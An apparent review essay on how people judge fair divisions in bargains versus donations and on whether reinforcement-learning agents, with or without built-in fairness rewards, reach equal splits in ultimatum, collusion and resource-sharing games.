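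Another experiment, with 754 participants, varied how much the weaker party stood to lose. The colleague's bonus, for example, was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 dollars. Le Pargneux and Cushman expected people to disapprove more of his refusal as the stakes rose, because his bargaining position became weaker. The average ratings across scenarios barely changed, at 33, 31 and 31, which suggests that people do not work out a bargain in detail. This result is not decisive, because one man has to do the whole job and a bargain would give it to the same man at all three bonus levels. Money is a better test because people can divide it in any proportion.

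### Bargains and gifts

In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one better off than the other. The parties negotiated on a take-it-or-leave-it basis in one study and could trade with a third party in the other. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party in both, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. But when the money was a donation, so that nobody had to agree to anything, participants reversed their judgments. A preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants.

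The preprint *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal in a larger sample of 6,304 participants in nine countries, so the result is unlikely to reflect a distinctly American attitude to business.

A fair-minded person might make both judgments, as Ann and Ben's case shows. If they bargain over 100 and only Ann has an alternative, worth 20, the Nash solution gives her 60 and Ben 40. Now suppose Ann already has 20, Ben has nothing, and a donor has 100 to give them. To leave them with the same amount, the donor has to give Ann 40 and Ben 60. The first split equalises what each gains from the agreement, and the second equalises what each ends up with.

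People who always preferred equal shares would not favour the advantaged party in one setting and the disadvantaged party in the other. People who think the better-off deserve more should favour the advantaged party in the donation as well. A concern for total welfare does not easily explain the reversal either, because if money is worth more to the poorer person, that is a reason to favour the poorer person in both settings.

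Defenders of an inborn taste for equality can still reasonably reply that people may be born wanting equality but learn from their culture, or from the situation, what should be equal. In the bargain, for example, 60 and 40 is an equal division of the 80 that the agreement adds. The experiments are strong evidence against a taste for equal shares of the total, but much weaker evidence against this more flexible view.

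People also differ in which rule they follow. *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, a preprint on divisions among 2 to 18 people, compares three rules: equal shares, proportional shares, and equal gains from the agreement, which is the Nash solution here. Suppose Ann could make 20 alone and Ben 10, and together they make 60. Equal shares give each of them 30. Equal gains give Ann 35 and Ben 25. Shares proportional to what each could make alone give Ann 40 and Ben 20.

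The 378 participants made six choices each. Proportional shares best described about half of the participants, the Nash solution about 40 per cent, and equal shares fewer than 10 per cent. Proportional shares and the Nash solution both favour Ann in the example with Ann and Ben, so the average choice can favour the stronger party even if many people are not following the Nash solution. When participants could only move a slider to change the shares, those in the Nash group got close to the Nash solution but were imprecise. When they also had a button for each rule, they tended to choose it exactly. They seem to have had a rough sense of the solution and recognised it when they saw it.

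### Standards people bring to a bargain

Critics have questioned whether resource-rational contractualism explains moral judgment at all. Part of the dispute comes from the word "contractualist", which the 2024 paper on rule-breaking explicitly uses for both contract traditions.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object in their commentary, *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, that the theory merges the two views and so overlooks how moral standards influence the way people bargain. They think models of moral thinking need to include standards of fairness and differences between individuals, especially where the parties are unequal.

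This objection seems serious to me. A contractarian expects Ann's outside option to count in her favour, whereas a contractualist may ask her to set it aside. A theory that allows for both kinds of agreement can explain a judgment of 60 and 40 as well as one of 50 and 50, so its proponents need to say in advance which kind people will have in mind. The contrast between bargains and donations helps because it specifies a condition under which power should stop counting, but it doesn't predict which standard people will apply when they bargain. The finding that people fall into groups that use different rules also supports Rompikuntla and Shivnekar's request to include individual differences.

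Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios whose outcomes were rational in Nash's sense. More than 80 per cent considered one outcome immoral, and the most common response to the other was also to condemn it. A theory can correctly predict what people will agree to even if most people think the agreement is wrong. These two scenarios don't refute the results from nine countries, but they show that people don't approve of every rational bargain.

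Le Pargneux and Cushman would probably accept this. They expect people to condemn a mafia boss who uses his power for extortion, and they did not test cases where the job leaves the weaker party worse off. People may therefore let power affect a deal only if both sides benefit and neither has coerced the other. The condition against coercion resembles Gauthier's proviso.

For this reason I doubt Le Pargneux and Cushman's claim that their results are hard to reconcile with Gauthier's and Binmore's theories. They argue that Gauthier's starting position stops people from using their bargaining power. But his proviso rules out only advantages gained by making others worse off, and Sam did not push Frank's ring into the well. Binmore puts his bargainers behind a veil of ignorance, but he also expects a society's standards to adjust over time until fair shares reflect real power.

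In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise the more general problem that other moral theories can also treat rules and habits as shortcuts towards an ideal. If the ideal were the best overall consequences, for example, people would still follow simple rules most of the time. Evidence that people use shortcuts therefore doesn't show that the ideal is agreement. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource rational contractualism*, Levine and her co-authors reply to the commentaries and use them to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

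### A mental process, a learned norm or acceptance of the status quo

The experiments fit the idea that people imagine a bargain and judge by its outcome. They also fit a simpler explanation, that participants recognised a negotiation and applied the norm they had already learned for it, as the Orma did when they recognised the harambee in an economist's game. Nearly everyone has bought or sold things or worked for pay, and has learned that a person with other offers can ask for more.

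The scenarios provide some evidence for this. The effect was largest for the business deal with the 100,000-dollar bonus. Participants rated a refusal by the colleague who would get no bonus at 69, and a refusal by the one who would get it at 21. For the two painters caught in the rain, one of whom had worked on his picture for months and the other for half an hour, the ratings were 46 and 36. Le Pargneux and Cushman acknowledge that business may have its own norms. It would be odd for the setting to matter this much if people imagined a bargain in the same way everywhere, though the stakes also differed between the scenarios.

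A good test would study people with little experience of bargaining, such as young children or members of societies with few markets. If they also favoured the party with the better alternative, it would be hard to explain that judgment as a norm learned in the marketplace. Agreement across nine countries is weaker evidence against that explanation, because people negotiate over prices and wages almost everywhere.

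Simple acceptance of the status quo is the least convincing explanation, because the same advantage counts for a person in a bargain and against him in a donation. Judgments that follow bargaining power can still help preserve inequality. In one of Le Pargneux and Cushman's scenarios, Brian and George are negotiating a deal, and one of them has to spend a day travelling to the other's office. Brian can make a similar deal with someone else, while George's company will be at risk without this one. Participants were more tolerant when Brian refused to go than when George did, so the man who already had more options could also more easily avoid the trip.

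Landowners can gain from such judgments too. The neighbours may think a 70-30 split fair if they see the harvest as a bargain between an owner with many possible tenants and a tenant with nowhere else to go, but they may think she should get more if they see it as food for two families. The tenant might judge differently. Le Pargneux and Cushman note that in economic games, people with more power often think it fair to take more. Some studies have found that people with less power also think it fair that they get less, as we would expect of the tenant on Guala's account.

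## Do reward-maximising artificial agents reach fair splits by themselves?

Participants in fairness experiments have all grown up among people who share, haggle and complain, so it is hard to tell whether bargaining alone could have produced their standards of fairness. Reward-maximising agents allow a cleaner test because their designers can leave fairness out of the reward. If two agents, each rewarded only with its own share of the money, end up splitting it equally, then fair division does not require a disposition towards fairness.

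Such a result would show that self-interested bargaining can produce fair behaviour, but not that human fairness arose this way. The designers still decide what the agents remember, which offers they can make and how often they meet, and these choices can matter as much as the reward.

### Early learners

In 1995, the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a simple learning rule and compared it with experimental data. An agent adds up what each of its actions has earned so far and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. If offering 4 has earned 60 and offering 5 has earned 20, the agent is three times as likely to offer 4 as 5.

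Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two learners play the ultimatum game repeatedly with 63 units to divide. The agents kept a running average of what each action had earned and mostly chose the action with the highest average. They did not otherwise remember earlier rounds. The responder saw each offer before accepting or rejecting it, and learned to accept. Offers always settled below 10 units.

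A stubborn responder got more. When it refused anything below 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. In a further experiment, both agents learned and remembered the last move, and offers settled at 55 or 56. Zhong and colleagues could not explain why this was more than half. But they had given the responder a rule that each offer it accepted became its new minimum. The proposer therefore could not lower an accepted offer without being refused, so the high offers were due in large part to stubbornness that was built into the responder rather than learned.

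Zhong and colleagues also let learners play against fixed agents that always demanded 70, 50 or 30. The learners averaged 40.1 points, while the fixed agents that demanded 50 averaged 43.8. When learners could also meet each other, their average fell to 30.2, and that of the agents demanding 50 fell to 35.1. As in Torsell's model, agents that always demanded half scored higher than those that adapted to their partner.

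### How Q-learning works

Many later studies use Q-learning, which lets an agent take future rewards into account. The agent keeps a table with a number, called Q, for each action in each situation, or state. This number estimates how much reward the action will bring from now on. After each action, the agent updates the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

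The learning rate, α, determines how far one experience changes the estimate. With α at 0.1, the agent keeps nine tenths of the old value. The discount factor, γ, determines how much the agent values future rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward in the next round is worth nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

Suppose an agent has a Q of 2 for offering half. It makes the offer and earns 0.5, and the best Q in the next state is 3. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.12. If the agent keeps earning 0.5 in every round, the value settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

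The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally picks one at random. Without these random choices, it might never learn that another action yields more reward.

### Two agents and three offers

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of the bargaining account. Two Q-learners take turns as proposer and responder in an ultimatum game over a sum of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses the lowest offer it will accept from the same three values, without seeing the offer. Each agent has a separate Q-table for each role, and the state is the offer and minimum from the previous round. An agent picks at random once in a hundred rounds. Its reward is the money it receives.

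*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Ou and colleagues, reports that with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, about 85 per cent of learners rewarded only with money came to offer and demand 0.5. The rest offered and accepted 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues divide the learning into two phases. In the first, the agents learn to reach deals. While proposers still offer at random, a responder that demands at least 0.8 gets a deal only a third of the time, so responders stop demanding it. Proposers then stop offering 0.8, because smaller offers succeed too. An offer of 0.3 always fails when the responder's minimum is 0.5, so that combination disappears as well. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly all rounds end in a deal, and three combinations remain: an offer of 0.5 with a minimum of 0.5, an offer of 0.3 with a minimum of 0.3, and an offer of 0.5 with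 a minimum of 0.3.

In the second phase, the agents settle on one deal. A proposer that offers 0.5 to an undemanding responder eventually tries 0.3, and the responder accepts. The responder had no incentive to demand 0.5, because it was already getting 0.5 whether or not it did.

When both agents choose 0.3, the responder may try demanding 0.5, in which case the deal fails and both get nothing. If the proposer then offers 0.5, both agents start earning steadily from equal shares and keep to them. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder goes back to accepting it, and the unequal deal becomes just as stable.

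### When refusing pays

A little arithmetic shows why the future has to count for so much. Suppose the roles are fixed, which Zheng and colleagues found makes little difference to the results. With γ at 0.9, accepting 0.3 for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to the responder, and getting 0.5 for ever is worth 5. If the responder has to refuse k times before the proposer gives in, refusing is worth

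0.9^k × 5

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, accepting 0.3 for ever is worth 3. Refusing until the offer rises to 0.5 is worth more than that if it takes no more than four refusals. When γ is 0.1, accepting 0.3 for ever is worth 0.33, while getting 0.5 after a single refusal is worth only 0.06. As expected, short-sighted learners with a low learning rate settled on the low offer.

The same formula helps explain why fair play became less common when Zheng and colleagues raised the low offer. The shares of fair play in the table are theirs. The other figures follow from the payoffs, assuming that all other deals were at the low offer.

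| Low offer | Share of fair play | Refusals worth making to get 0.5 | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | almost 100% | up to 15 | about 0.50 |
| 0.25 | about 80% | up to 6 | about 0.45 |
| 0.45 | about 50% | none (one breaks even) | about 0.48 |

The remaining pairs split the money 55 to 45, so the drop to 50 per cent is less serious than it sounds. Responders accept slightly unfair offers but reject very unfair ones, and the average offer stays close to half throughout.

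Refusals influence proposers most in the early rounds. The agents start with random Q values between 0 and 1, so a few failed deals can change which offer a proposer prefers. But a proposer that has kept 0.7 for a long time has a Q value of about 7 for the low offer and about 5 for the fair one, and one refusal lowers the 7 only to about 6.75. Zheng and colleagues report that once preferences have formed, random choices rarely change them. Identical agents can therefore end up with different customs depending on their first rounds, much as Skyrms's populations did.

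A low learning rate helps because it keeps one odd round from overturning what an agent has learned. When Zheng and colleagues set both the learning rate (α) and the discount factor (γ) to 0.9, the agents gave weight to future rewards but overwrote past learning too quickly for a stable pattern to form.

### Is nothing external needed?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising accumulated reward is enough to explain fairness and that "exogenous factors are not needed", meaning the reputation, empathy, noise and population structure that earlier models relied on. The claim is correct in the sense that their two agents do without reputation and empathy, but the set-up includes several other conditions that fairness depends on.

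Repeated interaction can help fair splits last. A responder who refuses a low offer loses out now and gains later only if the same proposer comes back. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) show the effect of repetition mathematically in a population where successful strategies spread. Offers and demands in their game are either half or a small amount. If partners meet only once, low offers and low demands are stable, while fair ones are not. If they meet repeatedly, fair strategies can resist unfair ones. In longer games, for example, fairness can last between responders that always demand half and proposers that offer whatever the responder last demanded.

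Repeated play also limits the comparison with people, who refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. A trained agent might do the same at first, because its table would still contain the values it learned from playing with a regular partner. This resembles Binmore's suggestion that players bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. But the agents learn very slowly. Zheng and colleagues let them play 100 million rounds before measuring the result, which would take 190 years at one round a minute. People can't learn fairness that way on their own, so they would have to learn much of it from others.

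The order of moves matters too. Zheng and colleagues' responder commits to a minimum before it sees the offer, so it never has to turn down an offer it has already seen. In the early experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the responder saw the offer first and learned to accept almost anything. That experiment also left out memory and future rewards, so it does not show how much the order of moves contributed.

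The biggest problem is that an equal split was one of only three options, and always the middle one. Zheng and colleagues varied the low and high offers but kept the middle at 0.5. The high offer almost never survived, even when they lowered it to around 0.6, which suggests that responders do not just push for as much as possible. But a middle option has an advantage whatever its size, because it succeeds more often than a high demand and yields more than a low one. If the options were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, refusing 0.3 to get 0.4 would still be worth up to two failed rounds. Nothing in the explanation depends on the middle option being half, so an obvious next experiment is to make that option unfair.

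### More offers to choose from

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers are continuous, and expect that deep learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, could extend their model. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained neural networks to negotiate with continuous offers. How fairly the networks behaved depended on how their opponents responded. They learned to exploit opponents whose concessions depended only on time, but reached fairer results with some that reacted to the other side's behaviour. In some cases they did this by making threats that would not have been in their interest to carry out.

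The tendency towards fairness persists in a larger population. When Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents in a line, each playing with its two neighbours, fair play still exceeded 80 per cent. A 2025 model by Wu and colleagues uses a two-dimensional grid and has agents raise, lower or keep their current offer and minimum instead of choosing from a fixed menu. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model produced more fairness than one in which agents copy successful neighbours, and that learners again did best when they valued both past experience and future reward. Zheng, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that other learning rules might reproduce the same human behaviour, and that researchers have done little to test directly whether people learn this way.

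Results from a different algorithm are less encouraging. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, study bargaining between a firm and a job candidate who have equal claims to the money. Their agents can offer any multiple of a small fraction of the total, such as a sixteenth. After each round, an agent sees what every strategy would have earned against its opponent. It then chooses the one that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a small penalty for departing from a fixed reference strategy.

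Kamp and Fish prove that in the ultimatum game, these agents settle on a share for the responder equal to the lowest of three starting numbers: the proposer's first offer, the responder's first minimum and the responder's reference minimum. If these are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, the responder gets 0.25. The split is equal only if the lowest number is 0.5.

They also study a game in which a responder who refuses an offer can make a counter-offer, but only after a delay. The firm begins by offering half to each of two candidates. The candidate initially willing to accept a sixteenth ends up with that share, while the one who initially demands fifteen sixteenths gets the full demand. In simulations across a range of starting strategies, the agents usually settled on unequal shares.

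This doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues' result, because the agents also differ in other ways. Kamp and Fish's learners don't react to the partner's last move or weigh future rewards, so a responder cannot learn to refuse now to get a better offer later. Still, their result shows that self-interested learning, even by a sensible method, can preserve whatever inequality the agents start with.

### Agents in unequal positions

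In *Decoding fairness*, both agents get nothing if they fail to agree. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, tested Q-learners whose alternatives to agreement differ. Each agent runs a firm and chooses its output, in steps of three units up to 45. Both firms sell at the same price, which is 91 minus their total output, so they can earn more if both limit output. The agents cannot communicate or pay each other, but they remember the last round.

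When both firms have costs of 19 per unit, ordinary competition leads them to produce 48 units in total and earn 1,152 between them. The most they could earn together is 1,296, and the learning agents earned about 1,275. In more than 60 per cent of runs, neither agent could have gained by departing from its strategy for a round. Martin and colleagues then lowered one firm's costs and raised the other's, in six steps, to see how the agents would divide the extra profit.

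The profits came closest to equal relative gains, a rule under which both firms' profits rise by the same proportion over what they would get without cooperation. Suppose one firm has costs of 10 and the other has costs of 28. If each firm's rival produced its maximum of 45 units, the first firm could earn 324 and the second only 81, so under equal relative gains the first firm earns four times as much as the second when they cooperate. Equal relative gains is Binmore's proportional rule with each firm's disagreement payoff as its social index. A version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicted total profits almost as well, but a rule of equal profits fitted badly when the firms' costs differed a lot.

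A contractarian would predict this result, which is also an example of the threat advantage that Rawls objected to. The agents' restraint towards each other comes at the expense of their customers, who have no part in the bargain. The customers get about 40 units at a price of 51, when competition would have given them 48 at a price of 43.

When Martin and colleagues removed the agents' memory, both firms went back to competing. Memory and concern for the future thus allow self-interested learners to cooperate, but they do not guarantee equal shares. An equal split is most likely between agents that meet repeatedly, have the same alternatives and can easily find the equal division. Short-sighted learners tend to accept low offers, and learners with unequal alternatives tend to reach unequal deals.

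### Group votes and reputations

The rule for accepting an offer can also push self-interested learners towards larger offers. In *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016), a proposer made one offer to a whole group. If enough responders accepted, they split it equally. Otherwise nobody got anything. A population of 50 agents learned by Roth and Erev's rule.

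Offers were higher when more responders had to accept. Suppose there are four responders and each accepts a certain offer 80 per cent of the time. If one acceptance is enough, the offer succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time. If all four must accept, it succeeds only 41 per cent of the time, so the proposer has a strong reason to offer more. Larger groups raised offers further when the rule was strict but lowered them when it was lenient, because a proposer facing many responders could count on a few accepting very little.

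Responders also demanded more in larger groups. Santos and colleagues explain that each responder receives only a small part of any offer, so it loses little by setting its minimum too high, and learning does less to lower it. Average minimums therefore move towards the middle of the range for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Akdeniz and van Veelen objected to the same effect in models that rely on random strategies. An offer of half is also not an equal split in this game. With four responders, it leaves the proposer with 50 per cent and each responder with 12.5 per cent, whereas equal shares for all five would require an offer of 80 per cent.

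Reputation allows agents to cooperate even when they never meet the same partner again. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this with a game in which one agent decides whether to give up 1 unit so that another receives 10. The agents are Q-learners, divided into a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5. They can see whether a partner belongs to their own group and whether it has a good or bad reputation. After each decision, a social norm determines the deciding agent's new reputation. Fairness here means that the two groups earn similar amounts on average.

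Under a norm called Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. When this norm applied to everyone, the learners reached high levels of cooperation and fairness. Smit and Santos also tried Stern Judging within groups and, between groups, a simpler norm that always treats helping as good and refusing as bad. Some populations still became cooperative and fair, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation.

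The agents in this model have no preference for their own group, so the unequal outcomes come from what they learn under the norm. Smit and Santos fix that norm in advance. They also credit each benefit an agent receives to that agent's last action in the same kind of encounter, which helps it connect giving with receiving. Their results show that self-interested learners can treat two groups fairly under a suitable norm, but leave open whether such learners would develop that norm on their own.

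## What changes when a concern for fairness is built into learning agents?

Smit and Santos imposed a norm on their learners but still rewarded each one only for its own payoff. Designers can also build a concern for fairness into the reward, which is the closest artificial counterpart to an inborn disposition. But a human disposition had to survive natural selection, whereas a designer can choose any standard of fairness, even one that lowers the agent's own payoff.

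### Disliking inequality

An early attempt is *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, AAMAS 2008), which applies Fehr and Schmidt's formula, under the name Homo Egualis, to agents that learn how much to claim. Each agent keeps a bell curve of possible claims. In every round it tries the centre of the curve and a random draw from it, and shifts the centre towards the draw if the draw scored higher on the formula. An agent may therefore prefer less money if the result is less unequal.

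In the ultimatum game over 100 units, only the proposer learns. The responder follows a fixed rule and refuses any division that the formula values below zero. With a weight of 0.6 on being behind, the results were:

| Weight on being ahead | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 | 27.7 |

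The formula predicts these divisions almost exactly, including 27.3 for the responder in the last row, so the experiments mainly test the learning method. But they also show how little fairness a mild dislike of inequality can produce. In a game for three agents who all disliked inequality, two took their shares in turn and the third got what was left. They ended with 41, 41 and 18, and the third would have refused anything below 15.8.

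Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to games in which agents move around a grid and share a resource. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. An agent can't clean and eat at the same time, so each does best if the others do the cleaning.

In a game like this, one agent may eat an apple now and another a moment later, which nobody would call unfair. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the rule as

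new running total = γλ × old running total + latest reward

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an agent that ate an apple one step ago has a running total of 0.9 and one that has just eaten has 1, so they count as nearly equal. The agent then learns from

modified reward = reward − a × average shortfall − b × average lead

An agent's average shortfall is how far it is behind the other agents on average, counting zero for any it isn't behind. Its average lead is calculated the same way from how far it is ahead. If three agents have running totals of 10, 4 and 4, the first has an average lead of 6 and loses 6b. Each of the others has an average shortfall of 3 and loses 3a.

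The two penalties encourage different behaviour. An agent that dislikes being ahead can reduce its penalty by leaving the apples to others and cleaning the river, so nobody has to force it to do so. An agent that dislikes being behind can reduce its penalty by earning more or by making others earn less. If the game lets agents punish each other, this agent has a reason to attack those who take too much, which may teach them to take less. Both penalties also apply immediately, whereas the apples that grow because of a clean river come later. The title of Hughes and colleagues' paper, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, states their main result.

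### Which inequalities should count?

An agent that punishes those ahead of it helps the group only if they got ahead by taking too much. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when some agents earn more for the same behaviour. In their version of the game Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. Agents can also zap each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Five agents got a reward of 1.5 per apple and the other five got 0.5, so the first five earned three times as much for the same number of apples.

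With the modified reward, the low earners lost so much for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried a second method, social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average running total to its own differs from a target, here equality. Under this method, both groups zapped equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners, who had done nothing wrong, because knocking one of them out narrowed the gap.

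Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's running total with that agent's own best and worst so far. Their example is two prisoners who can stay silent or betray each other. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence he gets. If both stay silent, he serves six years and the other serves one. His possible sentences run from five to eight years and the other's from zero to three, so each is two thirds of the way from his worst outcome to his best, and they are equal by this measure. The comparison resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which also measures what people get against the best they could have had.

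They made two further changes. The designer can set larger penalties by hand for agents whose actions affect others more. Agents also no longer need to know everyone's running total, since each observes the agents it can see and passes on its estimates of the rest. With all three changes, low earners stopped singling out high earners in Harvest. In a two-agent game where picking up a coin of the other agent's colour reduces the other's reward, both learned to collect only coins of their own colour. Agents without a concern for fairness picked up coins of both colours and earned about zero on average.

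I think the correction solves the problem of misdirected punishment, but it does so by changing what counts as fair. An agent that gets a third as much for the same apple no longer has grounds for complaint. Because the measure uses the best running total an agent has reached so far, it also adjusts to low expectations. An agent that has never had more than 30 counts 30 as its full potential, much like the tenant on Guala's account. The designer has to decide which inequalities are a natural part of an agent's position and which are unfair, and no learning method can make that decision.

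### Maximising the total or the product

Designers can also give all agents a common goal, a welfare function that ranks joint outcomes. Researchers most often use total payoff. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, replace the total with the product of the payoffs, as in the Nash solution. They use logarithms, because whatever makes a product largest also makes the sum of the logarithms largest. Each agent maximises

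log(own payoff) + c × sum of log(payoff) over the other agents

If c is 0, the agent is selfish. If c is 1, all agents try to maximize the same product of payoffs. Payoffs must be positive because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The logarithm gives more weight to agents that have little. One more apple matters about ten times as much for an agent that has 2 as for an agent that has 20. This also makes cheating less attractive. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate, and a lone cheat gets 4 while the victim gets 1. Cooperation is stable if

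c ≥ (log 4 − log 3)/(log 3 − log 1)

which is about 0.26. If agents cared about each other's payoffs without the logarithm, c would have to be at least 0.5, because the victim loses 2 and the cheat gains 1. With the logarithm, the victim's fall from 3 to 1 counts almost four times as much as the cheat's rise from 3 to 4.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea in Cleanup with seven agents and c set to 1. When the agents maximised the product, the group ended up eating about 120 apples per episode, in roughly equal numbers. When they maximised the total, the group ate only about 40. Two agents ate the apples while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini index, which is zero when all agents eat the same amount and 0.86 when one of the seven eats everything, was near 0.8.

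The agents trained to maximise the total must have produced a smaller total because they failed to learn the best behaviour, since no outcome can have a larger total than the one that maximises it. Xu and colleagues explain that when every agent gets credit for every apple, an agent's reward depends very little on its own actions. An agent that stands idle while two others eat gets no clear signal to act differently. The product weakens this effect because the logarithm shrinks the credit an agent gets for apples eaten by others who already have plenty.

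Reducing c, which gives each agent's own apples more weight, helped further. Groups did best with c at 0.7 and worst with c at 1, while at 0.2 the agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. So agents with partial concern for others produced more for everyone than agents with complete concern. Xu and colleagues tested only this game, in which apples were fairly plentiful, and they have not proved that their method settles on a stable outcome. They acknowledge that a better learning method might also improve the total.

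### How many agents need to care about fairness?

In these games every agent had the same concern for fairness. Zhang and colleagues, whose money-only learners usually settled on half, also studied learners with a second goal. Each agent keeps two Q-tables, one for money and one for fairness. The fairness table records a reward r whenever both players end up with the same amount. To choose an action, the agent combines the tables:

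combined value = (1 − w) × money value + w × fairness value

As the weight w on fairness rises, proposers more often offer half, until they almost always do. Responders change less predictably. Most demand half when the weight is small, most will accept 0.3 when it is moderate, and most demand half again when it is heavy.

The middle stage makes sense once we look at the proposers. By then they offer half anyway, so a responder's minimum matters only when a proposer makes a low offer by accident. If the responder accepts 0.3, it gets the money but no fairness reward. If it refuses, both players get nothing, which counts as equal and so earns r. Considering only the immediate reward, refusing is better if

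w × r > (1 − w) × 0.3

When r is 0.2, this requires w to be above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that most responders accepted low offers at a weight of 0.5 and refused them at 0.8, consistent with the formula. They describe the responders in the middle stage as forgiving. Refusing low offers had protected responders from greedy proposers, and responders stopped refusing once proposers had their own reason to be fair.

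The fairness reward is flawed because it treats an outcome where both players get nothing as a success. When only fairness was rewarded, responders chose each of the three possible minimums about equally often. Proposers offered half, so deals failed when the minimum was 0.8, about a third of the time, and these failures did not lower the agents' reward. People who object to equality on principle often say that it can be achieved by making everyone worse off, as happened here.

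In a second version, only the responder cared about fairness. The proposer wanted money and remembered its own last offer but not the responder's last demand. When the responder gave little weight to fairness, both settled on 0.3. As that weight rose, the proposer came to offer half, so a concern for fairness on one side can be enough to produce equal offers. Without any such concern, the learners no longer reached equal shares as they had in *Decoding fairness*. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited memory. Self-interest had produced fair offers only when proposers kept track of how responders behaved.

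Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, ask how many fair agents it takes to change a population. They simulate 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who offer or demand either 0.5 or 0.1 of the total and copy others who earn more. They then add AI agents that never learn. Some AI proposers always offer half, and some AI responders always refuse less than half.

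AI responders had a much larger effect than AI proposers. When people copied others almost at random, a single AI responder was enough to make nearly everyone fair. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 AI responders, and AI proposers on their own had no effect. A proposer who offers half to everybody gives people no reason to demand half, because those who would accept anything earn just as much. A responder who refuses low offers gives proposers a reason to be fair, because stingy proposers earn less. Once human proposers have switched to offering half, demanding half no longer lowers a responder's earnings, and people can pick up the habit by copying the AI responders.

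Song and colleagues then designed a selective proposer, which offers half to responders who demand it and 0.1 to everyone else. About eight of these had the same effect as the 58 responders. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this mechanism commitment, because a responder with a high minimum gets better offers if the proposer knows about it.

The selective proposers were less reliable, leading to full fairness in about half of the settings that Song and colleagues tried, compared with about 88 per cent for the unconditional agents, though the second figure includes mixed groups of proposers and responders. The model also assumes that selective agents know every responder's minimum in advance. Their fairness is also strange, because they give the least to the people who ask for the least. A person too poor or too timid to refuse an offer of 0.1 would get a worse deal from a selective agent than from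 one that always offers half.

### When two fair agents cannot agree

The agents in all of these models meet others whose idea of fairness, if they have one, is the same as their own. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens when different designers train agents separately. For instance, two companies might each train an agent to negotiate for them without agreeing on what counts as a fair deal.

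Their simplest example is a game in which two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and neither is better for both agents. The agents could also toss a coin that both can see, and choose B on heads and S on tails. On average, this gives the first agent 3 and the second 1.5.

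| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Total payoff favours B, the payoff of the worst-off favours S, and the Nash product favours the coin toss. A fair coin is also better than a biased one. If they choose B with probability p, the product is

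(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

which is largest when p is one half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution agrees, because the coin toss gives each agent 75 per cent of its best payoff.

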